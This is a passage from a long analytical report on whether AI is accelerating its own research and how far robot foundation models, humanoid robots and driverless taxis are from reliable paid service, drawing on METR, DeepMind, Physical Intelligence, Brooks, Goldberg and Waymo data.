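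Defenders of the feedback argument reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that AI can often learn from smaller ones, which could considerably relax the compute limit. The argument then also depends on how well AI chooses experiments, since a system that writes code quickly but chooses experiments badly would use up the available compute sooner. In OpenAI's internal results, AI was far more successful at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code. This suggests that AI will speed up some parts of the work much more than others, and that the slow parts will then take up more of the remaining time.

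### Companies with something to gain

On 26 October, three days before METR's staff finished their work, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of the business plan. A company with that plan benefits if investors believe that recursive self-improvement has begun.

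It also has reason to play down the speed-up, since reaching a safety threshold can bring new obligations and attention from regulators. Its public wording in August was more cautious than its private estimate. Sarma and colleagues call AI's effect on AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains, but warn that companies may hesitate to share it because of competition and worries about regulation. These conflicting incentives make it hard to guess whether the published figures are too high or too low.

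### Measurements that could settle it

A lasting feedback loop should make the pace keep rising. If Anthropic's models improve at twice the old rate both this year and next, AI will have given research a one-time boost, and growth will be a faster but steady exponential. If the pace reaches three or four times the old rate, the feedback explanation becomes much stronger. One more year may not be enough to tell, because a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 times the old rate would stay inside METR's present interval. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks, so the comparison needs harder tasks.

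Companies could make the feedback model testable by publishing three series: the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of human and AI research labour, and the compute used for experiments. Outsiders could then estimate how quickly research productivity is falling and check whether progress is past the threshold for acceleration. METR has seen some of this data for Anthropic. Publishing it a year late would probably give competitors little help.

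An experiment could separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, and the same reluctance among programmers spoiled METR's second trial. But a company could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and compare how much each group's work improves the next system. The teams would have to keep the same share of compute, or the experiment would also measure the effect of differences in compute.

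Public contests provide a smaller check that doesn't require any company's permission. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, and METR has sorted the improvements into human and AI contributions. If AI agents began to set most of the records and the records also fell faster, that would be evidence that AI is speeding up this kind of work. However, a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so even a clear result would not show how quickly frontier models can improve themselves.

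## Whether progress in AI software carries over to robots

People still do most of the world's physical work, however fast AI companies learn to improve their models. Many technology leaders expect robots to take over much of it soon. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia believe that an approach like the one behind chatbots will produce humanoid robots that can perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. Huang told journalists in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem" and not one five years away, Scientific American reported.

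The technical argument comes from companies that train robots. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model built by the start-up Physical Intelligence. They observe that language models acquire general abilities from large and varied data and can combine things they learned separately. A robot that has learned to open doors and pick up vegetables should likewise be able to load an air fryer that nobody has shown it how to use. Ai and colleagues admit that earlier robot models could rarely combine skills this way, and often struggled even with instructions from their own training data.

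### How a vision-language-action model works

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters. Its developers began with Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text, and added a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce movements.

The model receives images from up to four cameras, including earlier frames taken a second apart, along with the robot's joint positions and a prompt. It then produces 50 movement commands at once, enough for one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new set based on newer images.

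As in other imitation learning, training makes the recorded movements more probable. In symbols, it maximises the average of

log π(a | o, c)

where a is the recorded run of movements, o is what the cameras and joints registered just before, and c is the prompt. People often do the same task in different ways, which causes a problem. If half of them reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement knocks it over. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them in five steps, so that it can settle on one way or the other.

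Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and included these labels in the prompt with the instruction. This allowed them to train on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. When the robot is working, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. To add further detail to the prompt, another model breaks a job such as cleaning a kitchen into steps, and an image generator can draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

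Advances in AI software directly improve much of this system. A better vision-language model recognises more objects and handles more unusual requests, such as picking up "the object I would use to eat soup", and a better image generator produces better pictures of the goal. But the internet contains almost no records of the commands that make a robot arm move, and critics doubt that developers can collect enough of them, or the right kind.

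### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks describes the business case for humanoids as their makers' promise that the machines can take over a person's job without anyone redesigning the work. That requires hands about as capable as a person's, and Brooks argues that human hands depend on touch.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, such as the vibrations when an object starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

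Most robot training data contain little information about touch or force. Brooks singles out Tesla and the robot company Figure, which planned to teach their humanoids largely from videos of people at work. A video shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed. Teleoperation records the robot's movements, but the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a roboticist at his company, who estimates that robots taught this way are precise to between 1 and 3 centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, which also needs little force and no finger control beyond opening and closing the hand.

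Brooks then challenges the comparison with earlier successes of machine learning. Engineers put speech, images and text into a suitable form before networks learned from them, although people often say the networks learned from raw data. Speech systems cut sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands. Image systems arrange pixels in a grid, so that neighbouring points stay together. Language models divide text into some 50,000 common pieces and turn each into a long list of numbers. These forms built on technologies for recording speech, pictures and writing so that other people could hear or see them later, and nobody has developed an equivalent for touch.

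The argument is strongest against learning from video alone. When readers of the essay objected that robots could use other sensors, Brooks replied that he did not dispute this and was claiming only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. One reader raised a harder objection. Sceptics used to say that machines could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text, and they were wrong. The reader asked whether enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way.

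A language model learns from text and produces text, but a robot has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. Recordings of real robots do include the commands sent to the motors, so the objection is stronger for them. The match experiment also leaves room for doubt, since the woman did light the match. It shows that a person used to touch is much slower without it, but not that a machine designed to use cameras on its wrists must fail.

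The argument about data formats seems weaker. Engineers used the formats they had, and a network might still learn from a cruder signal. Many newer vision models use a more general design instead of the specialised one that Brooks credits for the success of image labelling.

### A data gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that large models and enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that the data will arrive soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a model learns from 15 trillion pieces of text, each worth three-quarters of a word, someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop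 would need about 90,000 years to read them all.

The largest robot data set Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings, which companies had collected in less than a year. He wrote that at that rate, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT.

He does not expect simulation or online video to fill the gap soon. Simulated robots can learn to walk and do backflips, but handling an object depends on friction and tiny deformations where surfaces meet. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough.

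Goldberg's date assumes that companies will keep collecting data at the same rate, which is also an extrapolation, but a linear one. Companies have already exceeded that rate. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the amount collected each year were double that of the year before, it would take about 11 years.

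Money might not be the main obstacle either. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. At $20 an hour, the operators' wages would come to about $17.5 billion, less than half of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. The robots would cost extra, and about 440,000 people would have to operate them full time for a year. That would be a huge undertaking, but possible if investors were confident it would work.

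It is also unclear whether robots need that much data. π0.7 began with a model that had already learned to recognise objects and follow instructions, so the robot data mainly had to teach it how to move. Children also manage with far less. Yann LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, or less than two years of continuous data.

LeCun takes this as support for his view that AI must first learn how the physical world behaves, largely by watching it. In 2025 he told an audience at MIT that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be generally useful. If he is right, collecting another 100,000 years of demonstrations would be an inefficient substitute for a better method. But a better method could also make Goldberg's gap much smaller by reducing the amount of data robots need.

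Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sort packages. The machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, in which people write and test each part separately. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, as Huang does in selling chips and Brooks does in the wheeled warehouse robots his company makes.

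### Variety matters more than hours

A robot may learn very little about folding shirts from twenty-two years of sorting packages. Published experiments suggest that the variety of the training data matters at least as much as the amount.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations in the training data. The robots' performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects they had learned from, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two simple tasks in new surroundings. This power law implies diminishing returns, because each further cut in the error requires several times as many places.

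Ai and colleagues ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With the labels for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without the labels it sometimes got worse. In another test, removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks made the model much worse at unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random 20% did far less harm.

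These results support the optimists' claim that more data can produce more general skill. They are far more limited than the scaling laws for language models, which cover many orders of magnitude. The folding experiment covered little more than a threefold increase in data on a single task.

### What π0.7 can do

On tasks that appear in its training data, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time. It can make espresso, fold boxes and laundry, peel vegetables and replace the bag in a rubbish bin. Earlier models usually needed extra training on each such task. Without that training, π0.7 roughly matches versions that received it. All its robots use simple two-fingered grippers, and the model has no input for touch.

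Robots can now do some impressive tasks, including some that go beyond what one might have expected from Brooks's essay. Brooks cited Holson's list of 15 challenges that any eight-year-old could manage to show how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence took up several of them, and its model π0.7 can make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out. But none of these tasks requires a robot to find something by feel, as in Brooks's own example of reaching into a bag, recognising the objects inside without seeing them and pulling out the right one.

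The success rate falls to between 60% and 80% when the task is new, or when the model has data for the task only from other robots. Ai and colleagues tested the second case by having π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from smaller robots. They compared it with ten of the most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with these arms.

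| | Success rate | Share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

This shows that the skill transferred to a very different machine, even though the larger arms required a different way of gripping the cloth. It doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as people do, because the people were controlling an unfamiliar robot with two-fingered grippers. The experts failed one time in five, so the equipment is probably part of the problem, and better AI alone may not solve it.

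Robots still need help with longer tasks that are new to them. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used those spoken instructions to train a model to generate the instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot did about as well as it had with the human coach. If this method works widely, it weakens Goldberg's argument, because a few sentences are much easier to collect than hours of teleoperation data.

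Ai and colleagues caution that their data set is too large for them to know which tasks are new to the model. A task similar to loading an air fryer may appear in it under another name.

### Five fingers and car parts

Robots with humanlike hands are less reliable. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to control an entire humanoid. The model can also learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The company tested it on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, and on a pair of Franka arms with two-fingered grippers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates.

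| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo, five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | Apollo, five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo, five-fingered hand | 32% |
| Pick things up from a shelf | Apollo, whole body | 76.3% |
| Pick things up from the floor | Apollo, whole body | 45.7% |
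| Pick things up and put them down | Franka arms, grippers | 74.2% |

The two light bulb results are what one would expect if touch matters. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up a thread that the bulb hides from the cameras, which a person would do mostly by feel. Unscrewing a bulb doesn't require this alignment. One pair of tasks is weak evidence, though, and a failure could also come from poor finger control or too few demonstrations.

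*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. The new version also worked 20% to 30% faster. Some tasks saw much larger gains. According to a Chinese technology report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

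The best-known result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the job. The robot worked on its own and succeeded 96% of the time.

This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the robot worked in a real factory on a job that a carmaker wants done. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the production line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to nearly 100%, whereas with 480 successes in 500 attempts the range would be about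 94% to 97%. Picking up rigid brackets is also much easier than tying a bag, so the result does little to weaken Brooks's argument about dexterity.

### Planning a job and moving the hand

DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. Parada describes the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as a vision-language model that works out the steps of a task, tracks progress and talks to people. If a step fails, the planner can try to correct the mistake. A vision-language-action model turns each step into movements.

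π0.7 showed the same division when it loaded the air fryer. It could already make the movements, but it needed a person, and later another model, to tell it which came next.

The results so far suggest that progress in AI software helps robots decide what to do next more than it helps them control the forces at their fingertips. Deciding what to do is mostly a problem of vision, language and planning, so robots can use much of that progress. Fingertip control still depends on robot data, sensors and hands, which don't automatically improve when a language model does.

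### One failure in a hundred

Robots also have to be more reliable than these results may suggest. LeCun's formula for errors in long answers also applies to physical work. If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10-step job | 100-step job |
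|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To finish a 100-step job 95% of the time, a robot needs a success rate of about 99.95% per step if any failure ruins the job. It can manage with a lower rate if it can notice its mistakes and try again. A robot that fails at 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those failures finishes the job as often as one that fails at 0.1% and repairs none.

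Language models have the same problem and reduce it partly by checking their work. This is unusually easy in software, where a programming agent can restore yesterday's version of a file, or try a problem ten times and keep the attempt that passes the tests. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it can't undo a broken glass or an injury, and each new attempt takes time to carry out physically.

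How reliable a robot needs to be depends on how serious its failures are. According to a seminar notice from MIT LIDS, a research laboratory, Ambi's machines have sorted 100 million packages in about 200,000 hours, or about 500 packages an hour. Goldberg reports that they drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%, which is good enough because a dropped package is a minor nuisance.

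Errors matter more on a car assembly line. If DeepMind's 96% figure is per bracket, a robot that picked 1,000 brackets in an eight-hour shift would get 40 wrong, or one every 12 minutes. 智东西 quotes a reader's comment that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. A carmaker could have a worker correct the errors, but would then save less labour.

### When a walking robot falls

A fall is among the most serious failures a humanoid robot can have, and Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size one when it is walking. Today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard whenever they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs may still be moving fast and hit anyone in the way.

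Small humanoids can give a misleading impression of how safe larger ones are. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much (2³), so Brooks reckons that moving it the same way takes eight times the energy. If it topples, it also falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. A 70-kilogram robot falling 80 centimetres releases about 550 joules, compared with 34 for a half-size copy falling half as far.

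Better software can make a two-legged robot fall less often, but the robot will be just as heavy when it does fall. Gemini Robotics 2 includes a model that can bring the robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. Stopping is a standard safeguard for machines that stand firmly on the floor, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing even when it stands still, and it may fall on someone if it loses power.

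Falls would also be frequent across a large fleet, even if each robot rarely fell. If 10,000 robots each walked for eight hours a day and fell once every 1,000 hours of walking, there would be 80 falls a day.

Not everyone expects the problem to last. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, has long argued that a legged robot needs the right physical springiness as well as good control. Early versions of Agility's humanoid, Digit, stored energy in fibreglass springs. In a comment under Brooks's essay, somebody writing for the company explained that control had since improved enough for motors to imitate the springs, a good example of software replacing hardware. The commenter also thought two years, or until autumn 2027, was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure and work beside people in industry. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a falling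 Digit, advised readers not to expect this soon.

Companies can avoid much of the danger by putting the robot on wheels. Brooks expects many of them to do this and still call the robots humanoids. A robot on wheels can't handle stairs or rough ground, but it can still use anything it has learned to do with its arms.

### Looking for a doubling time

None of these tests provides a robot equivalent of METR's time horizon for software. The companies choose their own tasks, change them between releases and seldom repeat an old test under the same conditions. On DeepMind's dustpan task, for example, Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% in July, while in November the baseline scored 0% and the new model 52%. The robot, the hand or the set-up must have differed, so comparing the July and November scores does not measure progress.

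Holson's and DeepMind's figures for the length of robot tasks shouldn't be combined into a doubling time, because they measure different things. In 2025 Holson described robots that learned activities lasting 10 to 30 seconds, the length of a typical demonstration. By July 2026, DeepMind was reporting tasks that lasted several minutes, but these were the longest jobs its system could plan, and it gave no success rate for them. If the figures were comparable, going from 20 seconds to five minutes in ten months would mean a doubling every two and a half months, faster than METR's trend for software.

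Driving provides the closest thing to a proper trend in physical skills. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used reports of how far Tesla's driving software went before a person had to take over. That distance was doubling about every 20 months, while the measures for most software skills in the study doubled every few months. Driving is an imperfect guide to robot hands because it involves avoiding objects rather than handling them. But it shows that a physical skill can improve steadily, with plenty of data, and still progress several times more slowly than software.

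The forecasts depend heavily on the pace of improvement. If every step is equally likely to fail, halving the failure rate doubles the length of job a robot can finish. Going from the 4% failure rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial to the 0.05% needed for a dependable 100-step job takes a little over six halvings. At METR's latest pace for software, 3.6 months per halving, that would take just under two years. At the pace of Tesla's driving software, it would take more than ten years.

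Those two answers happen to be close to Huang's and Brooks's timetables. Huang spoke of a few years, while Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A robot company could show which pace is more accurate by testing the same robot on the same manual tasks every few months and publishing every failure.

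## How long robots take to go from demonstration to service

Even if robot hands improve quickly, companies still have to turn a successful trial into a service that people pay for. Self-driving cars are the best guide to how long that takes, because they have the longest record. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Brooks recalls that most people began to think such cars were practical only in 2007, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged a race for driverless cars through mock city streets. Google started a project in 2009, and in 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars on a Californian freeway. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 33 years after Dickmanns's talk and 13 years after the race.

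A robot service has to cope with rare events that a demonstration may never encounter. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million). By August 2012 Google's cars had covered 300,000 miles. Simulations and less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, but no early demonstration could have shown that the cars were safe enough.

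### What companies promised

The race and Google's early drives set off a decade of dated promises.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a driverless car for ride-hailing, in high volume, in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
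| Tesla, 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| GM, 2017: a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | GM's Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, in San Francisco |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars of all kinds in 2026 |
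| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Google and GM each launched a first service about three years late. The promises of large fleets fell much further short, so the launch of a company's first driverless taxi is evidently little help in predicting when it will have 20,000.

Even after a service starts, it may not last. Cruise was the first company to run regular driverless taxis in the centre of a major city. In 2023 another car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person tens of feet. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, but in January 2026 Brooks still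 called the service a "facade".

The promise also narrowed. The term "self-driving car" once meant a car that a family could buy and send anywhere, but now it mostly means a taxi that a company runs within a fixed area.

### How fast Waymo is growing

Waymo reached its fourteenth city in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The company doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The total across all cities is at least 3,600. Brooks says about 4,000 are licensed in San Francisco alone, but that looks more like the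 national total.

The best figures on rides come from California, where companies must report them to the state. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If cars in other states are equally busy, the national total is about 610,000 rides a week, or 2.6 million a month. Herger asks in a title whether it is 4 million, which seems too high.

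| Period | Rides a week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025, all cities | 50,000 to 250,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 to September 2026, all cities | 250,000 to about 610,000 | 13 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California | about 240,000 to 357,000 | 21 months |

Waymo's rides have grown very fast, but the doubling time has lengthened, so the growth is slower than exponential. Some of the recent slowdown may be temporary. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in the summer, and its California rides rose about 24% in September, after it resumed using them. But September was only 8% above the best week in April.

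Driverless taxis arrived decades late, but they are now spreading quickly from a very small base. Waymo's passengers travelled about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter, while all the state's vehicles cover roughly 80 billion miles a quarter. Waymo's passenger miles would take about 15 years to reach a tenth of that total at 50% growth a year, or between nine and ten years at the faster national pace.

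A robotaxi fleet can also drive more without providing more service. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. They had no passenger for 47.9% of their third-quarter miles, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas.

### The people behind driverless cars

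A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much these cars still rely on people. Traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city, and stationary Waymos blocked many junctions. The company explained three days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for a response. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

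In normal conditions, this help takes few workers. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or around 1,760 a day and about 4 for every 100 rides. If each stop took a person five minutes, 18 people working eight-hour shifts could handle a day's stops, while ordinary taxis would need thousands of drivers for the same 44,000 daily rides. But a company that staffs for an average day can't cope when hundreds of cars have the same problem in the same hour. Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without remote help.

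Waymo also relies on people for physical work. It pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open, and employs others to clean and charge the cars. Brooks argues that the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless taxis make money. The cars needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so the rate had not yet fallen.

### Humanoids shipped, working and paying their way

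Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage, and shipment figures can overstate how many do useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays estimates by Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese company LinkerBot. Zhou thinks buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment.

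China shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*. The market leader, Unitree, shipped more than 5,500 in 2025 and made a profit that year. Its prospectus shows that nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from research and education. A maker can thus profit from robots that do no paid work. Unitree's shares still closed 460% up on their first day of trading in August 2026, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*.

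UBTech, which focuses on full-size robots for factories, sold about 1,000 of them in 2025 and still lost money. Several of its largest orders came from government-backed centres where people operate robots to record training data. These orders may lead to better robots later, but they aren't evidence that factories already find the robots worth buying.

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble. It counted more than 150 Chinese humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and cautioned against a flood of near-identical products that would leave less room for research. Other parts of the government want faster growth. Nexithon Technologies reports that the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies are aiming for the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026.

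Factories may be buying more now. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, expects China to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025, and attributes half of the demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations. A few uses look promising. The Chinese company Aitu has robots that succeed 97% of the time at separating pieces of fabric for sewing, and it estimates that they pay for themselves in 18 months. That estimate covers one narrow job, which doesn't obviously require a humanlike body.

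Tesla has promised more than any Chinese maker. In January 2025 Musk said the company's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year. He doubted it would build that many, but he was confident that it would build several thousand and that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

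Brooks mentions that the chief executive of another robot company expects 10% of US households to have humanoids by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, 650 times Zhou's estimate of the number installed worldwide in 2025.

### What Agility's accounts show

The American company Agility Robotics introduced its humanoid robot Digit in 2019, according to Contrary Research. Digit mostly carries plastic bins called totes around warehouses. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the logistics firm GXO tried the robot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024.

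Fortune (2024) reported a month later that Agility would roll out hundreds of Digits and planned thousands for the following year. Instead, its 2025 sales came to $1.8 million, against an operating loss of $140 million. In *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's analysis of the accounts, Sankar (2026) traces nearly two-thirds of those sales to the company's investors or other related parties. One investor bought five robots for about $210,000 each. At that price, Agility's robot sales for the year would amount to seven machines, though it also placed some with customers under rental and trial agreements.

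In the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and took in $174,362. Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month. At that rate, three or four robots would bring in about the same amount in six months.

Agility counts nine customer sites, but these include sites where Digit is about to start work, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), a Chinese summary of its filing. Nexithon Technologies found only single-digit numbers of robots at individual customers, including three at GXO and either three or eight at the parts maker Schaeffler, depending on whether the figure comes from Schaeffler or Agility. Amazon, an early investor, has finished several pilots but has not announced an order, and Agility says only that it hopes to work with Amazon again on the next model, as GeekWire reported.

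Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total. For comparison, Brooks cites his former company, Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of legless robots with humanlike upper bodies between 2012 and 2018. One of them ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory. Rethink still closed in 2018, so even putting thousands of robots in factories doesn't guarantee a lasting business.

### When renting a robot beats hiring a person

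Whether Digit is worth its rent depends on how many hours it works and how fast. If a robot works H hours a month at a fraction s of a person's speed, the customer pays

8,500 / (H × s)

dollars for as much work as a person does in an hour. Sankar estimates that a US warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits. At $26, a robot as fast as a person breaks even at about 327 hours a month, or two shifts. Agility says Digit can work 20 hours a day, or 600 hours a month, so it can break even only if it is at least 54% as fast as a person. At half a person's speed it would lose money for the customer even if it never missed an hour.

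The public evidence suggests that Digit has been slower than that. It took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Georgia, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis. That is 196 a day for the whole site, which the analysis likens to one person's output in a single shift. The average includes any days when the robots stood idle, and neither company has published the robots' working hours, so outsiders can't calculate their true speed.

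GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that its humanoids haven't yet produced a return and that he expects one in a couple of years. In November, GXO nevertheless signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, starting in late 2027. Apollo reached 96% of human efficiency in tests that included assembling kits of parts, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). If it could sustain that in a real warehouse and cost as much as Digit, two shifts would be enough to break even. But the deal goes ahead only if the robots meet agreed productivity and safety targets, and 1,000 robots would be few beside GXO's 150,000 employees.

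Agility's own large order has similar conditions. It is a single three-year contract for 1,000 Digit 5s, worth more than $300 million. The customer is a related party and will receive rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November.

### Whether the wait could get shorter

How long humanoids have taken depends on the starting point. Honda showed a walking humanoid in 1996, 28 years before GXO's contract, which is close to the 33 years between Dickmanns's talk and Waymo's public service. But only five years passed between the first Digit and that contract, compared with 11 between the start of Google's project and Waymo's public service. Digit had an easier start because a warehouse can keep people away from it. Once robots work among people, their makers will have to prove that accidents are rare enough, as makers of self-driving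 cars do.

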